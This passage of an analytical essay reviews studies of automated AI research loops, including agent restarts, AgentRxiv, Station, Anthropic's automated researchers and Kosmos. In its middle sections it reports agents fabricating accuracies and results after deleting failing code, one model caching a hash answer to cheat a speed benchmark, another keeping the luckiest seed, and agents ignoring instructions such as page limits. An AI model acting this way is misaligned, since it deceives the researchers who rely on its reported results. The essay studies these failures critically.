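The two findings can be reconciled. When Tam and colleagues drop old attempts, the agent still sees its latest ones, which are probably the most likely to keep it on its current approach. A full restart removes those as well. Their software also rebuilds the agent's instructions for every attempt, so the agent reads its history as short reports instead of continuing one long train of thought. Fork-and-flush is also consistent with this explanation, because its fresh agents keep all the old files.

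If that's right, the harm comes from the long session rather than from knowing what has already failed. An easy test would be to restart a group of stalled agents with empty sessions, give half of them a summary of the earlier attempts, and compare the two halves' results.

### A loop that changed its mind

A loop that keeps good notes can also start improving again after a plateau without a restart. In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent for 875 experiments on Karpathy's training task, where a lower score is better. They told it to review its whole log, check whether the latest results supported its hypothesis, and use the answer to plan the next experiments.

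The agent began by assuming that the model was too small. Making it bigger lowered the score from about 1.069 to 1.010, but even larger models were too slow to train in five minutes. The agent then added a lookup memory for short sequences of tokens, which needed little compute and lowered the score to 0.991. It concluded that the memory would work best with a smaller main network, the reverse of its original assumption. Shrinking the network lowered the score to 0.959.

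This is cumulative progress in a fairly strong sense. When the agent removed part of the memory from the smaller model, training sped up but the score got worse, so the later design depended on the earlier discovery. The agent also went beyond tuning by revising its view of what was holding the model back.

The run then got stuck anyway. The last 500 or so experiments were mostly small adjustments to the same design, and the run ended near 0.956.

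Yu and colleagues built the loop to compare with their full method, which adds a statistical model of the search. This model predicts the score of each untested change and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The method then runs the experiments that look promising or would reveal the most. When progress stalls, the language model can add new kinds of change for the statistical model to evaluate.

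The full method reached 0.934, while an ordinary autoresearch loop stopped at about 0.977. The search levelled off at a worse score when it could not add new kinds of change. It also did worse when it relied on the predicted score and ignored the uncertainty. Yu and colleagues conclude that the language-model loop had plenty of ideas but lacked a reliable estimate of which ones were worth testing.

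That's plausible, though the comparison isn't perfectly even. The language-model loop started from 1.069 and the other two from 1.007, so only the final scores are comparable. The full method also does much more computation before each experiment, and the headline comparison appears to use one run of each.

### How to tell when there's nothing left to find

Restarts become less effective with repetition. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, the three restarts on the rectangle task were followed by average gains of 11.2%, 4.8% and 1.7%. The paper attributes the decline to a ceiling, since most of its tasks have some upper limit. But every restart also begins from the team's best program, so the team may be running out of improvements among similar programs.

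On Karpathy's training task, there was almost certainly more to find when the teams' progress slowed. The last two restarts improved the score by only 0.1% and 0.3%, and the teams finished at 0.961 on average. Yu and colleagues' full method reached a better score, 0.934, with the same type of chip and the same five-minute limit, though the comparison is rough because the set-ups may differ in other ways.

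The variation between independent runs is another clue to why they stop improving. Cai and colleagues gave three small models logic problems with between 10 and 100,000 variables. Runs of the same model agreed closely when the problem was either easy or too hard for the model. They differed most when the model scored about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver. If separate runs all stop at the same score, they have probably reached some kind of limit.

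That limit may come from the method rather than the task. On the training task, single agents and groups of parallel agents both averaged 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.003 or less, and Yu and colleagues' ordinary loop stopped at 0.977. Someone who saw only those runs could reasonably have concluded that the task left no room for improvement.

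## Does it help agents to read earlier agents' work?

Stalled agents often improved again after a restart with an empty session, which might suggest that agents do better when they know less about earlier attempts. Researchers could test this by letting some agents read earlier agents' papers and comparing their results with those of agents that couldn't.

### Forty papers on one benchmark

Schmidgall and Moor tested this in March 2025 with AgentRxiv, a preprint server for agents. Each laboratory was a small team of agents in the roles of PhD student, postdoc, engineer and professor, all running on OpenAI's o3-mini. The team read papers, planned an experiment, wrote and ran the code, and wrote a report on the result. The team's task was to find better ways to prompt the small model GPT-4o mini to solve the 500 problems in MATH-500.

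When a laboratory searches the server, the software returns the stored papers closest in meaning to the query. The ranking doesn't account for a paper's quality, so the agents have to judge that from the text.

One laboratory raised the best score from 70.2% to 78.2% over forty papers when it had access to its own earlier papers. Schmidgall and Moor then repeated the run with access only to the human literature, and the best score levelled off at 73.4% to 73.8% after about ten papers.

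The second run, without the archive, also controls for luck, because its forty papers were separate attempts that couldn't draw on one another. Its result is about what luck alone would produce from forty equally good methods, so the laboratory in that run may not have improved anything.

The 78.2% is unlikely to be luck, though. If every method had a true accuracy of 70.2%, only about one run in 500 would contain a score that high. Schmidgall and Moor also did three more runs with access, which averaged 77.4%. But they show only one curve without access, and repeating that condition a few times would have made the comparison much stronger.

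Reading earlier papers therefore seems to have helped. But agents that can read their laboratory's earlier papers can keep adjusting its best prompt to the same 500 questions used to calculate the reported score, so part of the rise could come from gradually fitting the prompt to those questions.

### The winning method

The method that scored 78.2% is called Simultaneous Divergence Averaging. For each problem, it works as follows:

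1. Ask the model to solve the problem twice, once at a low "temperature", which makes its output more predictable, and once at a high one, which makes it more varied.
2. Take a final answer and a confidence score from each solution.
3. Measure how similar the two solutions are.
4. If they are similar enough, keep the answer with the higher confidence. If not, prompt the model again to reconcile them.

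The method uses at least two solutions per problem, but Schmidgall and Moor compare it with prompts that ask for only one. Researchers already knew that sampling several solutions and comparing them improves accuracy. Without a baseline that uses as many calls to the model, it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the new idea rather than the extra computation.

Schmidgall and Moor think this method may be new, but describe the better discoveries as "primarily perturbations of existing algorithms". They ran the abstracts of the top papers through three plagiarism detectors, which found no plagiarism. This is weak evidence of novelty, because a detector that looks for copied text won't flag an old idea in new words.

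The method did raise GPT-4o mini's accuracy on other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and from 36.4% to 38.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also rose from 74.9% to 81.6% on questions from the US medical licensing exams, a gain that quirks of the 500 maths problems can't explain.

Across five models, average accuracy on MATH-500, the benchmark the method was designed for, rose by only one point, from 82.3% to 83.3%, and accuracy on GPQA fell slightly. If the MATH-500 average includes GPT-4o mini's eight-point gain, the other four models must have got slightly worse on average.

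The baselines also seem inconsistent. GPT-4o mini's separate results on the four benchmarks average 61.2% without the method and 67.4% with it, a gain of 6.2 points. In the comparison across models, its averages on the same benchmarks are 64.5% and 68.3%, a gain of 3.8 points. Schmidgall and Moor don't explain the difference.

Success on other benchmarks also doesn't show that the method depended on earlier agents' papers. Before devising it, the laboratory had read human papers on checking solutions against each other and on structured prompts, and much of the method could have come from them. Reuse is clearer elsewhere in the run, where one later method combined ideas from two early ones and some papers present a second version of an earlier method. But nobody tested whether the scores dropped without the borrowed parts.

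### Three laboratories at once

In the next experiment, three laboratories worked in parallel, and each could read the others' papers as soon as they appeared. Together they wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8%. The cost rose from $92 to $280.

Unsurprisingly, 120 papers beat 40. A fairer comparison is with laboratories that wrote just as many papers each but read only their own. The three extra runs of that kind averaged 77.4%, and the three that shared papers averaged 78.7%. The 1.3-point difference is six or seven questions out of 500, which is at best weak evidence that laboratories gain from reading one another's papers as well as their own.

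Schmidgall and Moor emphasise that the parallel laboratories were faster, reaching 76.2% after seven papers, whereas the single laboratory needed 23. However, the count appears to be per laboratory, so the three would have written about 21 papers in total. Sharing would then have saved a lot of time but hardly any work. The laboratories also sometimes duplicated each other's experiments because they couldn't read about work in progress.

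### Invented results

AgentRxiv's scores are usable only because people checked them. When a program crashed, the repair tool often did whatever would make the error go away, including deleting the central part of the method. Sometimes it replaced that part with a placeholder, and the program printed realistic but randomly generated accuracies. In other cases the code was intact but never finished running, and the model made up numbers for the paper.

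Some plans could not work because they depended on setting the temperature, which several OpenAI models don't let users do. When the program failed, the agent removed the setting to fix the error and then described the method as if it had worked.

Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the system's incentives contributed to the fabrications. It scores draft papers by conference criteria and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which probably favours papers that report high accuracy. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any score, so fabrications shouldn't have affected the curves directly. But they don't describe removing false papers from the server, where later agents could still have read them.

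These models were from early 2025, and newer ones may do this less. The experiment shows that agents who read a partly unreliable archive can still make progress on a scored task when humans verify the scores, but it can't show that a shared archive works without supervision.

### Larger teams

Du and Chung's Station began with scored tasks and later took on unscored questions. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) describes a system in which agents already published papers for one another, with no central coordinator. Du and Chung later explained that this system simply returned the highest-scoring program at the end of a run.

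Chung and Du report that Station's agents set records on benchmarks in mathematics, computational biology and machine learning, including a clear improvement on AlphaEvolve at packing circles. The agents also devised a new method for combining measurements of gene activity in single cells from different batches. But comparing Station with other systems can't isolate the effect of reading papers, because they differ in many other ways.

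Anthropic's first team of automated researchers has the same problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

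The agents posted findings to a forum and uploaded copies of their code for the others to use. Wen and colleagues don't report a run without this sharing, so it's unclear how much it contributed. When they compared ways of sharing during development, agents did best when the software copied all the findings into each agent's own workspace. Agents that used a search tool instead could find only what they thought to look for.

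The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the server that scored them, so some of the accumulation was unhelpful. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds (starting points for the randomness in training), kept the luckiest result, and used that model to train the next generation.

Luck can't account for most of the gain, though. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, tasks the agents hadn't worked on. Another top method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. A production-scale trial with Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant improvement.

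In August 2026, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, did remove the sharing. It used teams of five agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. Each agent starts every attempt in a fresh session, with a file listing its previous attempts and their scores. It can also see a leaderboard of all methods and a shared forum with the other agents' results and code.

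For this archive, the agent has to describe its method before training the model, and the system freezes the description until the result arrives, so the agent can't change its account to fit the outcome. The same rule would suit other research loops too.

On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they're wrong, the full team closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score within 150 scored attempts, while a team without the forum and leaderboard closed 17.1%. This seems consistent with AgentRxiv, but Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, and repeats of the same version varied by more than this 6.2-point difference.

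In another of their comparisons, a team with the forum and a ready-made literature review, but no internet access, closed 29.4%, which is 6.1 points more than the full team. Taken at face value, the gain from removing internet access was about as large as the loss from removing the forum. A single run is not enough evidence that removing internet access helps, and the evidence that removing the forum hurts is no stronger.

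### Lessons that help and lessons that mislead

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran much more controlled tests of what agents gain from experience. They tested seven models on tasks such as speeding up a sorting program or fine-tuning a language model, and scored the results from 0 to 1.

For the first test, the researchers stopped each run about halfway and continued it in two ways from the same program. One agent kept its session and notes. The other started afresh, after the researchers had deleted the notes and the comments in the code. They then compared the next version each agent produced.

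Across 32 tasks, six of the seven models scored higher on average with their experience than without it. The gains ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi-K2.7-Code's average fell by 0.013 because a few unfinished versions scored zero, but it did better on 17 tasks and worse on 10. The small gain for Opus, the strongest model overall, may mean that better models benefit less from their notes, though the pattern across the seven models is rough.

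In the logs from the sorting task, GPT-5.5 had already learned from experience that one approach scored poorly, but the fresh copy, which lacked that experience, tried it right away. In another case, both agents had the same plan, but only the one with its history still had the finely tuned code that made the plan work.

Experience could also do harm. While working on a cryptographic calculation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried a better algorithm once, found it slow, and gave up on it. The agent that remembered this attempt stayed with a weaker approach, while the agent without that memory implemented the better algorithm properly and overtook the first agent.

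The second test was more like reading a paper. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on one task, then used it on other tasks of the same general kind. Li and colleagues compared scores with and without the lessons on 19 tasks, with three runs each.

The average change ranged from a gain of 0.093 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a loss of 0.021 for LongCat-2.0, which had benefited most from its experience within a task. DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about good habits, such as checking constraints and undoing changes that fail. Thirteen of its 57 runs had scored zero without these lessons, and none did with them. Opus spent six rounds trying to store answers for reuse, a trick from its earlier task, on a problem where the inputs rarely repeated.

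Gemini-3.1-Pro's lessons included a way to cheat. On a task to compute a cryptographic hash faster, the model computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.620, although the hash function was no faster. An archive can evidently pass on cheats as efficiently as legitimate methods, and the score may not reveal the cheating.

The form of the experience mattered too. These are the results for one model, GLM-5.2:

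| What GLM-5.2 could read | Change in average score | Change in best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Its own lessons | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Its own full workspace from the earlier task | −0.012 | −0.035 |
| Lessons written by LongCat-2.0 | −0.012 | −0.009 |

Lessons also beat full workspaces for the other two models in that comparison, presumably because they leave out details that apply only to the old task. Wen and colleagues' preference for copying everything to every agent is consistent with this, since their agents were sharing findings on the same problem.

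LongCat did worse with GLM's lessons than with its own, although GLM is the stronger model. Li and colleagues infer that agents reuse experience best when their own model wrote it. If so, archives like Station's, where models from several companies read each other's papers, would be less useful. But two models are little evidence for a general rule, and most of these changes are small enough that more runs could alter them.

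### When everyone reads everything

In theory, too much sharing can make a whole community worse at finding the truth. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with a simulation in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Its agents are like doctors choosing between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often, though they don't know the new one is better. Each doctor starts with a random opinion of the new treatment and uses whichever treatment looks better. They then revise their opinions based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

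Even if the new treatment works 55% of the time, about a quarter of trials with 20 patients will have more failures than successes. When every doctor sees every result, a few such trials early on can persuade all of them to abandon the new treatment. After that nobody tests it, so no new evidence can change their minds. If the doctors are instead arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, someone is more likely to keep testing long enough to learn that it works. In Zollman's simulations, the sparsely connected groups were right more often but took longer.

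Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later varied the model's settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) and found that less communication helps only when the problem is hard, for example because the group is small, the trials are small or the options are nearly equal. Teams of agents may often face such hard problems. Some of AgentRxiv's successive records were less than a point apart, on a test where chance alone typically shifts a score by about two points.

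Zollman's doctors only choose between two treatments, but researchers also combine ideas. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd studied this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). Volunteers played a computer game in which they combined ingredients into remedies, and good remedies became ingredients for better ones. To make the best remedies, they had to combine products from separate lines of development.

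In Derex and Boyd's game, when everyone in a group could see everyone else's work, they copied whoever was ahead and lost most of their variety. Groups split into partly isolated subgroups kept developing several approaches, and by combining these they made complex remedies that the fully connected groups never found. However, Derex and Boyd designed the game to reward variety. Splitting a group would probably just slow it down on a task with only one good approach.

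The AgentRxiv laboratories and Anthropic's nine agents could all see everything at once, like the fully connected groups. In one version of Anthropic's experiment, all nine agents had the same starting point and quickly concentrated on a few approaches. They still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline, but a team whose members each began from a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools, kept trying a wider variety of approaches and progressed much faster.

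This resembles Derex and Boyd's result, but the nine agents were copies of one model and might have had the same ideas without reading anything. A run without the forum would help to separate the two explanations.

The follow-up also weakens the case for variety. Chen and colleagues gave five agents different research directions supplied by human experts, but this didn't help. Across the ten problems, broader exploration was not associated with higher scores. On the sycophancy problem, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique, according to Anthropic, but the agents kept improving it. Perhaps variety matters less when the literature already contains a good method to refine.

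A direct test would give several laboratories the same budget and vary only whether they can read one another's papers immediately, after every ten papers, or never. AgentRxiv roughly covers the first and last conditions, but not the second, which Derex and Boyd's experiment suggests would work best.

### What gets passed on

AgentRxiv's laboratories did better with access to earlier work, while stalled agents did better after losing their history. These results are compatible because the stalled agents still built on earlier work. After a restart, they kept the best program and its score but lost the rest of the long session's record, including failed attempts, old lines of reasoning and premature conclusions about what can't work. AgentRxiv's laboratories also start each new project in a fresh session, with access to finished papers from earlier projects.

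Li and colleagues' halfway test is harder to reconcile with the other findings, because the agents that kept their full history usually did better. The likely reason is that the researchers assessed only the next version. They did this deliberately, since an agent that continues for longer may rediscover what they had erased, but it favours an agent that already has a record of what works.

The restart experiments gave each agent many more attempts and used runs that had already stalled. By Li and colleagues' measure, the fresh agent on the chip task would have failed, because its new design was at first slower than the inherited program and became faster only a few versions later.

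An archive can also record a conclusion without recording how weak the evidence for it was. DeepSeek's agent rejected the better algorithm after trying it only once. A note that it was "slow" would discourage later agents from trying it, but they would have a reason to try again if the note included the code and specified that one untuned version was slow.

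## What can loops discover when nothing is scored?

Most experiments so far used a score to decide which result was better. Without one, researchers need another way to judge results, and two studies from 2026 used human research as the standard. Du and Chung gave agents questions that human scientists had already answered, and the agents rediscovered more than half of the scientists' findings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions from two unpublished papers. The human authors then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

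### Rediscovering three papers

Du and Chung used Station, which they had earlier tried on scored tasks. They took their questions from three papers that the ICLR conference had selected for talks:

- Does a network that learned to play a box-pushing puzzle form internal plans, and how do they guide its moves?
- Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure, so that its outputs after one text can be predicted by combining its outputs after others?
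- How do recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, keep track of when each item appeared?

The agents had the question and the materials for experiments, such as the trained puzzle network, but not the paper's findings or internet access. Each run had six agents (three built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5) and lasted 300 steps. At every step, each agent read any new messages and results. It could then write to other agents, submit a paper to the internal archive, or ask a coding assistant to run an experiment. An automated reviewer decided whether to accept each paper. Ordinary agents left after at most 150 steps, but a successor could inherit an agent's name and private notes.

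Two additions are meant to stop agents from switching to easier questions. In the first, one agent stops doing research and becomes the Supervisor. The others must propose a research direction to it and commit to that direction for at least 60 steps. The Supervisor rejects almost all requests to switch earlier and can't suggest directions itself. The second addition, Meta Reflection, interrupts each agent every 50 steps and prompts it to review its work as an outside expert would, for example by checking whether it dismissed a whole method after one failed run.

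At the end, another agent turns the archive into a report of about 8,000 words. Before the runs, Du and Chung had split each human paper into 10 to 12 findings. A report gets credit for a finding only if it states the finding and gives evidence for it. GPT-5.5 marked the reports. One of the puzzle paper's authors also marked six of them without knowing which system wrote them, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 judgements.

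On average, Station recovered 62.7% of the findings. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one OpenAI agent hands out work to others, recovered 15.4%. The AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the language model. The other systems had at least as much time for experiments, and Station's lead wasn't just due to writing more. On the puzzle question, Station had recovered 72.4% of the findings after 100 steps, when it had produced about as much text as Codex did in a whole run. Codex finished with 6.1%.

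It's much less clear where this advantage comes from. When Du and Chung removed the Supervisor and Meta Reflection together, recovery on the puzzle question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, which was still three times the best rival's result. The rest of the lead could come from mixing models, from letting agents choose their own directions, or from the archive. Du and Chung acknowledge that they haven't separated these. They didn't run Station without its archive, which would show how much the agents gained from one another's papers.

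### Did later findings need earlier ones?

The puzzle question gives some indication, because some of its findings depend on earlier ones. To find a plan inside the network, a researcher first trains a probe, a small program that tries to predict from the network's internal activity where the player or a box will go. They can then change that activity and check whether the plan changes. An agent can't run this second test until someone has found which activity to change.

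Station recovered nearly all of the probing findings and 60.5% of those about changing plans. The rivals recovered some of the probing findings but none of those about changing plans, apparently because they had picked unsuitable things to probe. Without the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, Station's agents tended to keep probing instead of using what they'd found. This is decent evidence that agents can build on earlier results without a score, although the chain of results is short.

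Over longer periods the evidence is worse. Du and Chung also marked Station's work after 100 steps:

| Question | Kind of finding | By step 100 | By step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle network | What a probe can read | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Puzzle network | How plans form and change | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Puzzle network | Changing plans from inside | 63.0% | 60.5% |
| Language-model outputs | A simple structure exists | 100.0% | 100.0% |
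| Language-model outputs | The same relations hold for new text | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Language-model outputs | Using the relations to predict | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Recurrent networks | How linear networks forget | 51.9% | 60.5% |
| Recurrent networks | How nonlinear networks forget | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Recurrent networks | Trade-offs when memory is limited | 43.5% | 53.7% |

Average recovery rose from 61.2% to 62.7%, which is well within the variation between runs. By this measure, the last two-thirds of the run added almost nothing. A few rows had no room to rise, but most did, and one fell sharply, which could be chance because there were only three runs per question. The final report also has to fit three times as much work into about the same length, so some findings may have been left out.

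The checklist covers only what the human papers contained, so the agents could have spent those 200 steps on good discoveries of their own. One piece of evidence counts against this. One of the puzzle paper's authors rated the 24 research proposals that didn't overlap with the paper, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The author thought these dealt with minor details that would reveal little about the main question. The scores are low, but they are the opinion of one person who had already decided what was interesting about the subject.

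For the question about recurrent networks, agents had to train their own networks. They often worked on improving memory performance, which can be measured as a number, and paid less attention to explaining how the memory works.

### Could the agents have known the answers?

The puzzle paper came out in April 2025, and the models' training data ends at various dates between January 2025 and January 2026, so at least one model may have been trained on the paper. Du and Chung can't rule this out, but they point out that the rival systems ran on the same models and recovered little. Asking the models directly didn't produce most of the findings, and a report gets credit only if it includes experimental evidence.

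These are good replies to the charge that the agents recited the paper, but a vaguer kind of memory is harder to rule out. The rivals went wrong by probing the wrong things, and even a dim memory of the right target would help an agent choose what to probe. Only one of Station's six agents would need that memory, whereas each rival ran on a single model.

Stephen Chung is also an author of the puzzle paper. Someone who knows the answer can easily word the question or choose the materials in a way that points towards it. The rivals got the same question and materials, so this wouldn't explain Station's lead, but it could inflate the 75.8%. The ablation used only this question. From the two papers Chung didn't co-author, Station recovered 70.4% of the findings about language-model outputs and 41.9% of those about recurrent networks.

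### A discovery that depended on the settings

Two more tasks avoided this problem by using questions without a source paper. One was about subliminal learning, in which a language model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats too.

Station's agents trained the second model with adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the original model unchanged. An adapter's rank controls how complicated a change it can make. The agents found that the preference for cats transferred best at intermediate ranks. They then examined the adapters and found that a few directions in the early layers accounted for most of the effect. So they tried adapters in the early layers only, at a high rank where the transfer had failed before, and the preference transferred. When Du and Chung repeated the experiment, the second model named cats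 30.2% of the time, compared with 4.4% with adapters in every layer. The method also worked for four other animals.

Each step followed from the one before, and the last was new as far as Du and Chung know. The first two steps matched a paper that human researchers released after the models' training cutoff, so the agents couldn't have remembered them.

Du and Chung acknowledge follow-up work in which the pattern from the first step disappears when researchers tune the learning rate separately for each rank and use enough training data. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training settings, not from rank alone. The early-layer trick still works, but better settings might have prevented the problem it fixes. An agent can also match a human finding and share its flaws, which is a weakness of using human papers as the standard.

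On the other task, the agents looked for ways to stop image-reading models from describing things that aren't there. They found that halving the output of one component in the last two layers raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. Du and Chung then tested the change on 1,000 new examples, where the same model gained only 0.8 percentage points. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 points, so the change seems to help, but the first 40 examples gave a very poor estimate of how much.

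Du and Chung found these results by searching the agents' output for anything promising. That's a reasonable way to find discoveries, but it doesn't show how many of the agents' other claims would hold up.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues dealt with leakage by choosing papers that weren't public yet. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing what they did. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing its weights. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm that could detect, without access to the correct answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

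Each question went to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, rented chips and full internet access. The agents could start helper agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. They handled the engineering without human help, apart from one software bug. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their rented machines when these kept crashing. Of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

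The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, and recognised some of them as their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas poorly, using small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked. The personality agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after 5 hours. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such alarm could make good use of the model's inner workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

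The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections that the human reviewers later did. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent and ignored explicit instructions, including the page limit. They ended up with two thorough papers about why things didn't work.

Later work in these runs did depend on earlier work, but in an unhelpful way, because each failed test limited what the agent would try next. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

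Two papers are a tiny sample, as Kirgis and colleagues admit. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards negative results. I doubt that blind reviewers would have rated the papers much higher, since the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance either. The bigger uncertainty is whether the same thing would happen on other questions.

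Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own software. This agent found a dataset with real changes in it, which was an improvement, but it spent most of its money trying out hypotheses and had little left to test any of them properly. The money ran out after two days, and this agent also reported a negative result.

### Too few ideas, or stuck on one?

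Kirgis and colleagues disagree about what went wrong. The core team blames a lack of creativity and judgement, because the agents couldn't think of a better experiment or a new angle once their first ideas had failed. Some of their co-authors blame faulty reasoning, or "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents couldn't let go of an early conclusion. The difference matters because a fresh start should help an agent that is locked in, as it helped stalled agents on scored tasks, but an agent that has run out of ideas would probably end up in the same place.

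The study tested this by accident, because a software bug forced the alarm agent to start a new session 14 times and the personality agent 5 times. After each reset, the agent went back to its project files with a short note about the error. Neither agent changed course, and the alarm agent did no better despite having more resets.

So clearing the session isn't enough by itself. This doesn't rule out lock-in, because the files still contained the agent's earlier conclusions, and reading them could have led it to adopt those conclusions again. Fork-and-flush also kept the old files and worked, but it started four fresh agents and used the score to pick the best. Without a score, the loop needs another way to recognise that one of the four has found a better direction.

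The agents could have started helpers with no information about the failed approaches, but they rarely did. A proper test would stop a run when the agent gives up on its last positive idea, then continue it several times with its notes and several times with only the question and the data. The original authors could then review the results without knowing which continuations had the notes.

Station's results suggest that agents also give up too early. Its Supervisor keeps them on one direction for 60 steps, which seems to have helped. Kirgis and colleagues had a similar rule that an agent had to explore for 48 hours before it could start writing. But a helper agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, so the rule was weak.

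### How far apart are the two studies?

The two studies' results are closer than they first appear. In Du and Chung's comparison, a conventional set-up with one lead agent and several helpers recovered about 15% of the findings, which seems similar to the failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe. The marking also differed greatly between the studies. A Station report gets credit for each checklist finding it recovers and loses no marks for being dull or badly organised, so a report that recovers 60% of a good paper's findings could still be a bad paper.

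The questions differed as well. An agent given a trained network and asked whether the network forms plans has a strong hint about where to look. The alarm question required an invention that worked better than existing methods. Nobody will know how much of the gap is due to Station until someone gives it an unpublished question and lets the authors review the answer.

Newer models might also do better than the ones in either study. The research group Epoch AI has been testing recent models on its own work, including planning research projects, and judging them by the standards it applies to its staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), put Claude Fable 5.2 at 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra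 at 65%. None of the six models in the update met the employee standard on any task.

If the two rounds are comparable, Claude improved a lot within weeks. On research tasks, though, Hong found that familiar weaknesses remained. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the key findings. These tasks are separate from one another, so they don't test whether a model builds on its own results. Kirgis and colleagues cite another Epoch experiment that comes closer to testing this. Models played a complex board game 30 times and could write down lessons as they went, but they didn't get any better at it.

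### More cycles, more findings

Outside AI research, the best-known claim that a loop keeps discovering things is about Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific. Kosmos takes a dataset and a broad aim from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle, the system runs up to ten data analyses and literature searches, adds summaries of the results to a shared store, and uses the store to choose the next tasks.

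The scientists who worked with Kosmos reported that the number of valuable findings rose linearly with the number of cycles, up to 20. This shows that the system didn't stall within 20 cycles. But as with DeepScientist, unrelated attempts would give the same pattern, so it doesn't show that the findings built on each other. The scientists also estimated how long the same work would have taken them. That estimate roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, while the number of cycles quadrupled, so the later cycles each seem to have contributed less.

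Some findings within a run clearly built on earlier ones. In one run, Kosmos received chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and had to work out why cooling protects the brain from injury. It found that the biggest changes were in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then noticed that the raw materials had fallen while the products had risen, which suggested that the cells were recycling old nucleotides. Next it checked whether the cells were making new ones from scratch instead, and decided they weren't. A human team had reached the same main conclusion in work that wasn't public at the time. Kosmos's decision to rule out new nucleotides went further than the data allowed, since measurements from a single point in time can't show how fast a cell makes something.

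That fits a wider pattern in Kosmos's reliability. Experts checked 102 statements from three of its reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. Of the statements based on data analysis, 85.5% were accurate, as were 82.1% of those based on the literature. But only 57.9% were accurate among statements that combined the two into an interpretation, the kind a scientist would most want to build on.

### Theories that have to survive new experiments

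AutoCog, a system for psychology, has a better way of catching bad interpretations, because it runs a new experiment on people in every cycle. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, used it to study how people choose between two products when several experts of varying reliability have rated them. It works as follows:

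1. Start with two rival theories, each written as a program that predicts people's choices.
2. Design an experiment in which the two theories disagree.
3. Recruit people online and record what they choose.
4. Compare the choices with both predictions, and work out why the weaker theory failed.
5. Revise or replace the weaker theory, and go back to step 2.

Each theory still gets a score for how well it predicts people's behaviour in experiments that didn't exist when the agent wrote the theory. This makes the score harder to game than a fixed benchmark.

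In one run, AutoCog started from two established theories. Under the first, people follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product to the other. Under the second, they add up all the ratings, weighted by reliability. After five cycles and 250 participants, one of its two surviving theories gave an expert of reliability v the weight

w = v^γ,

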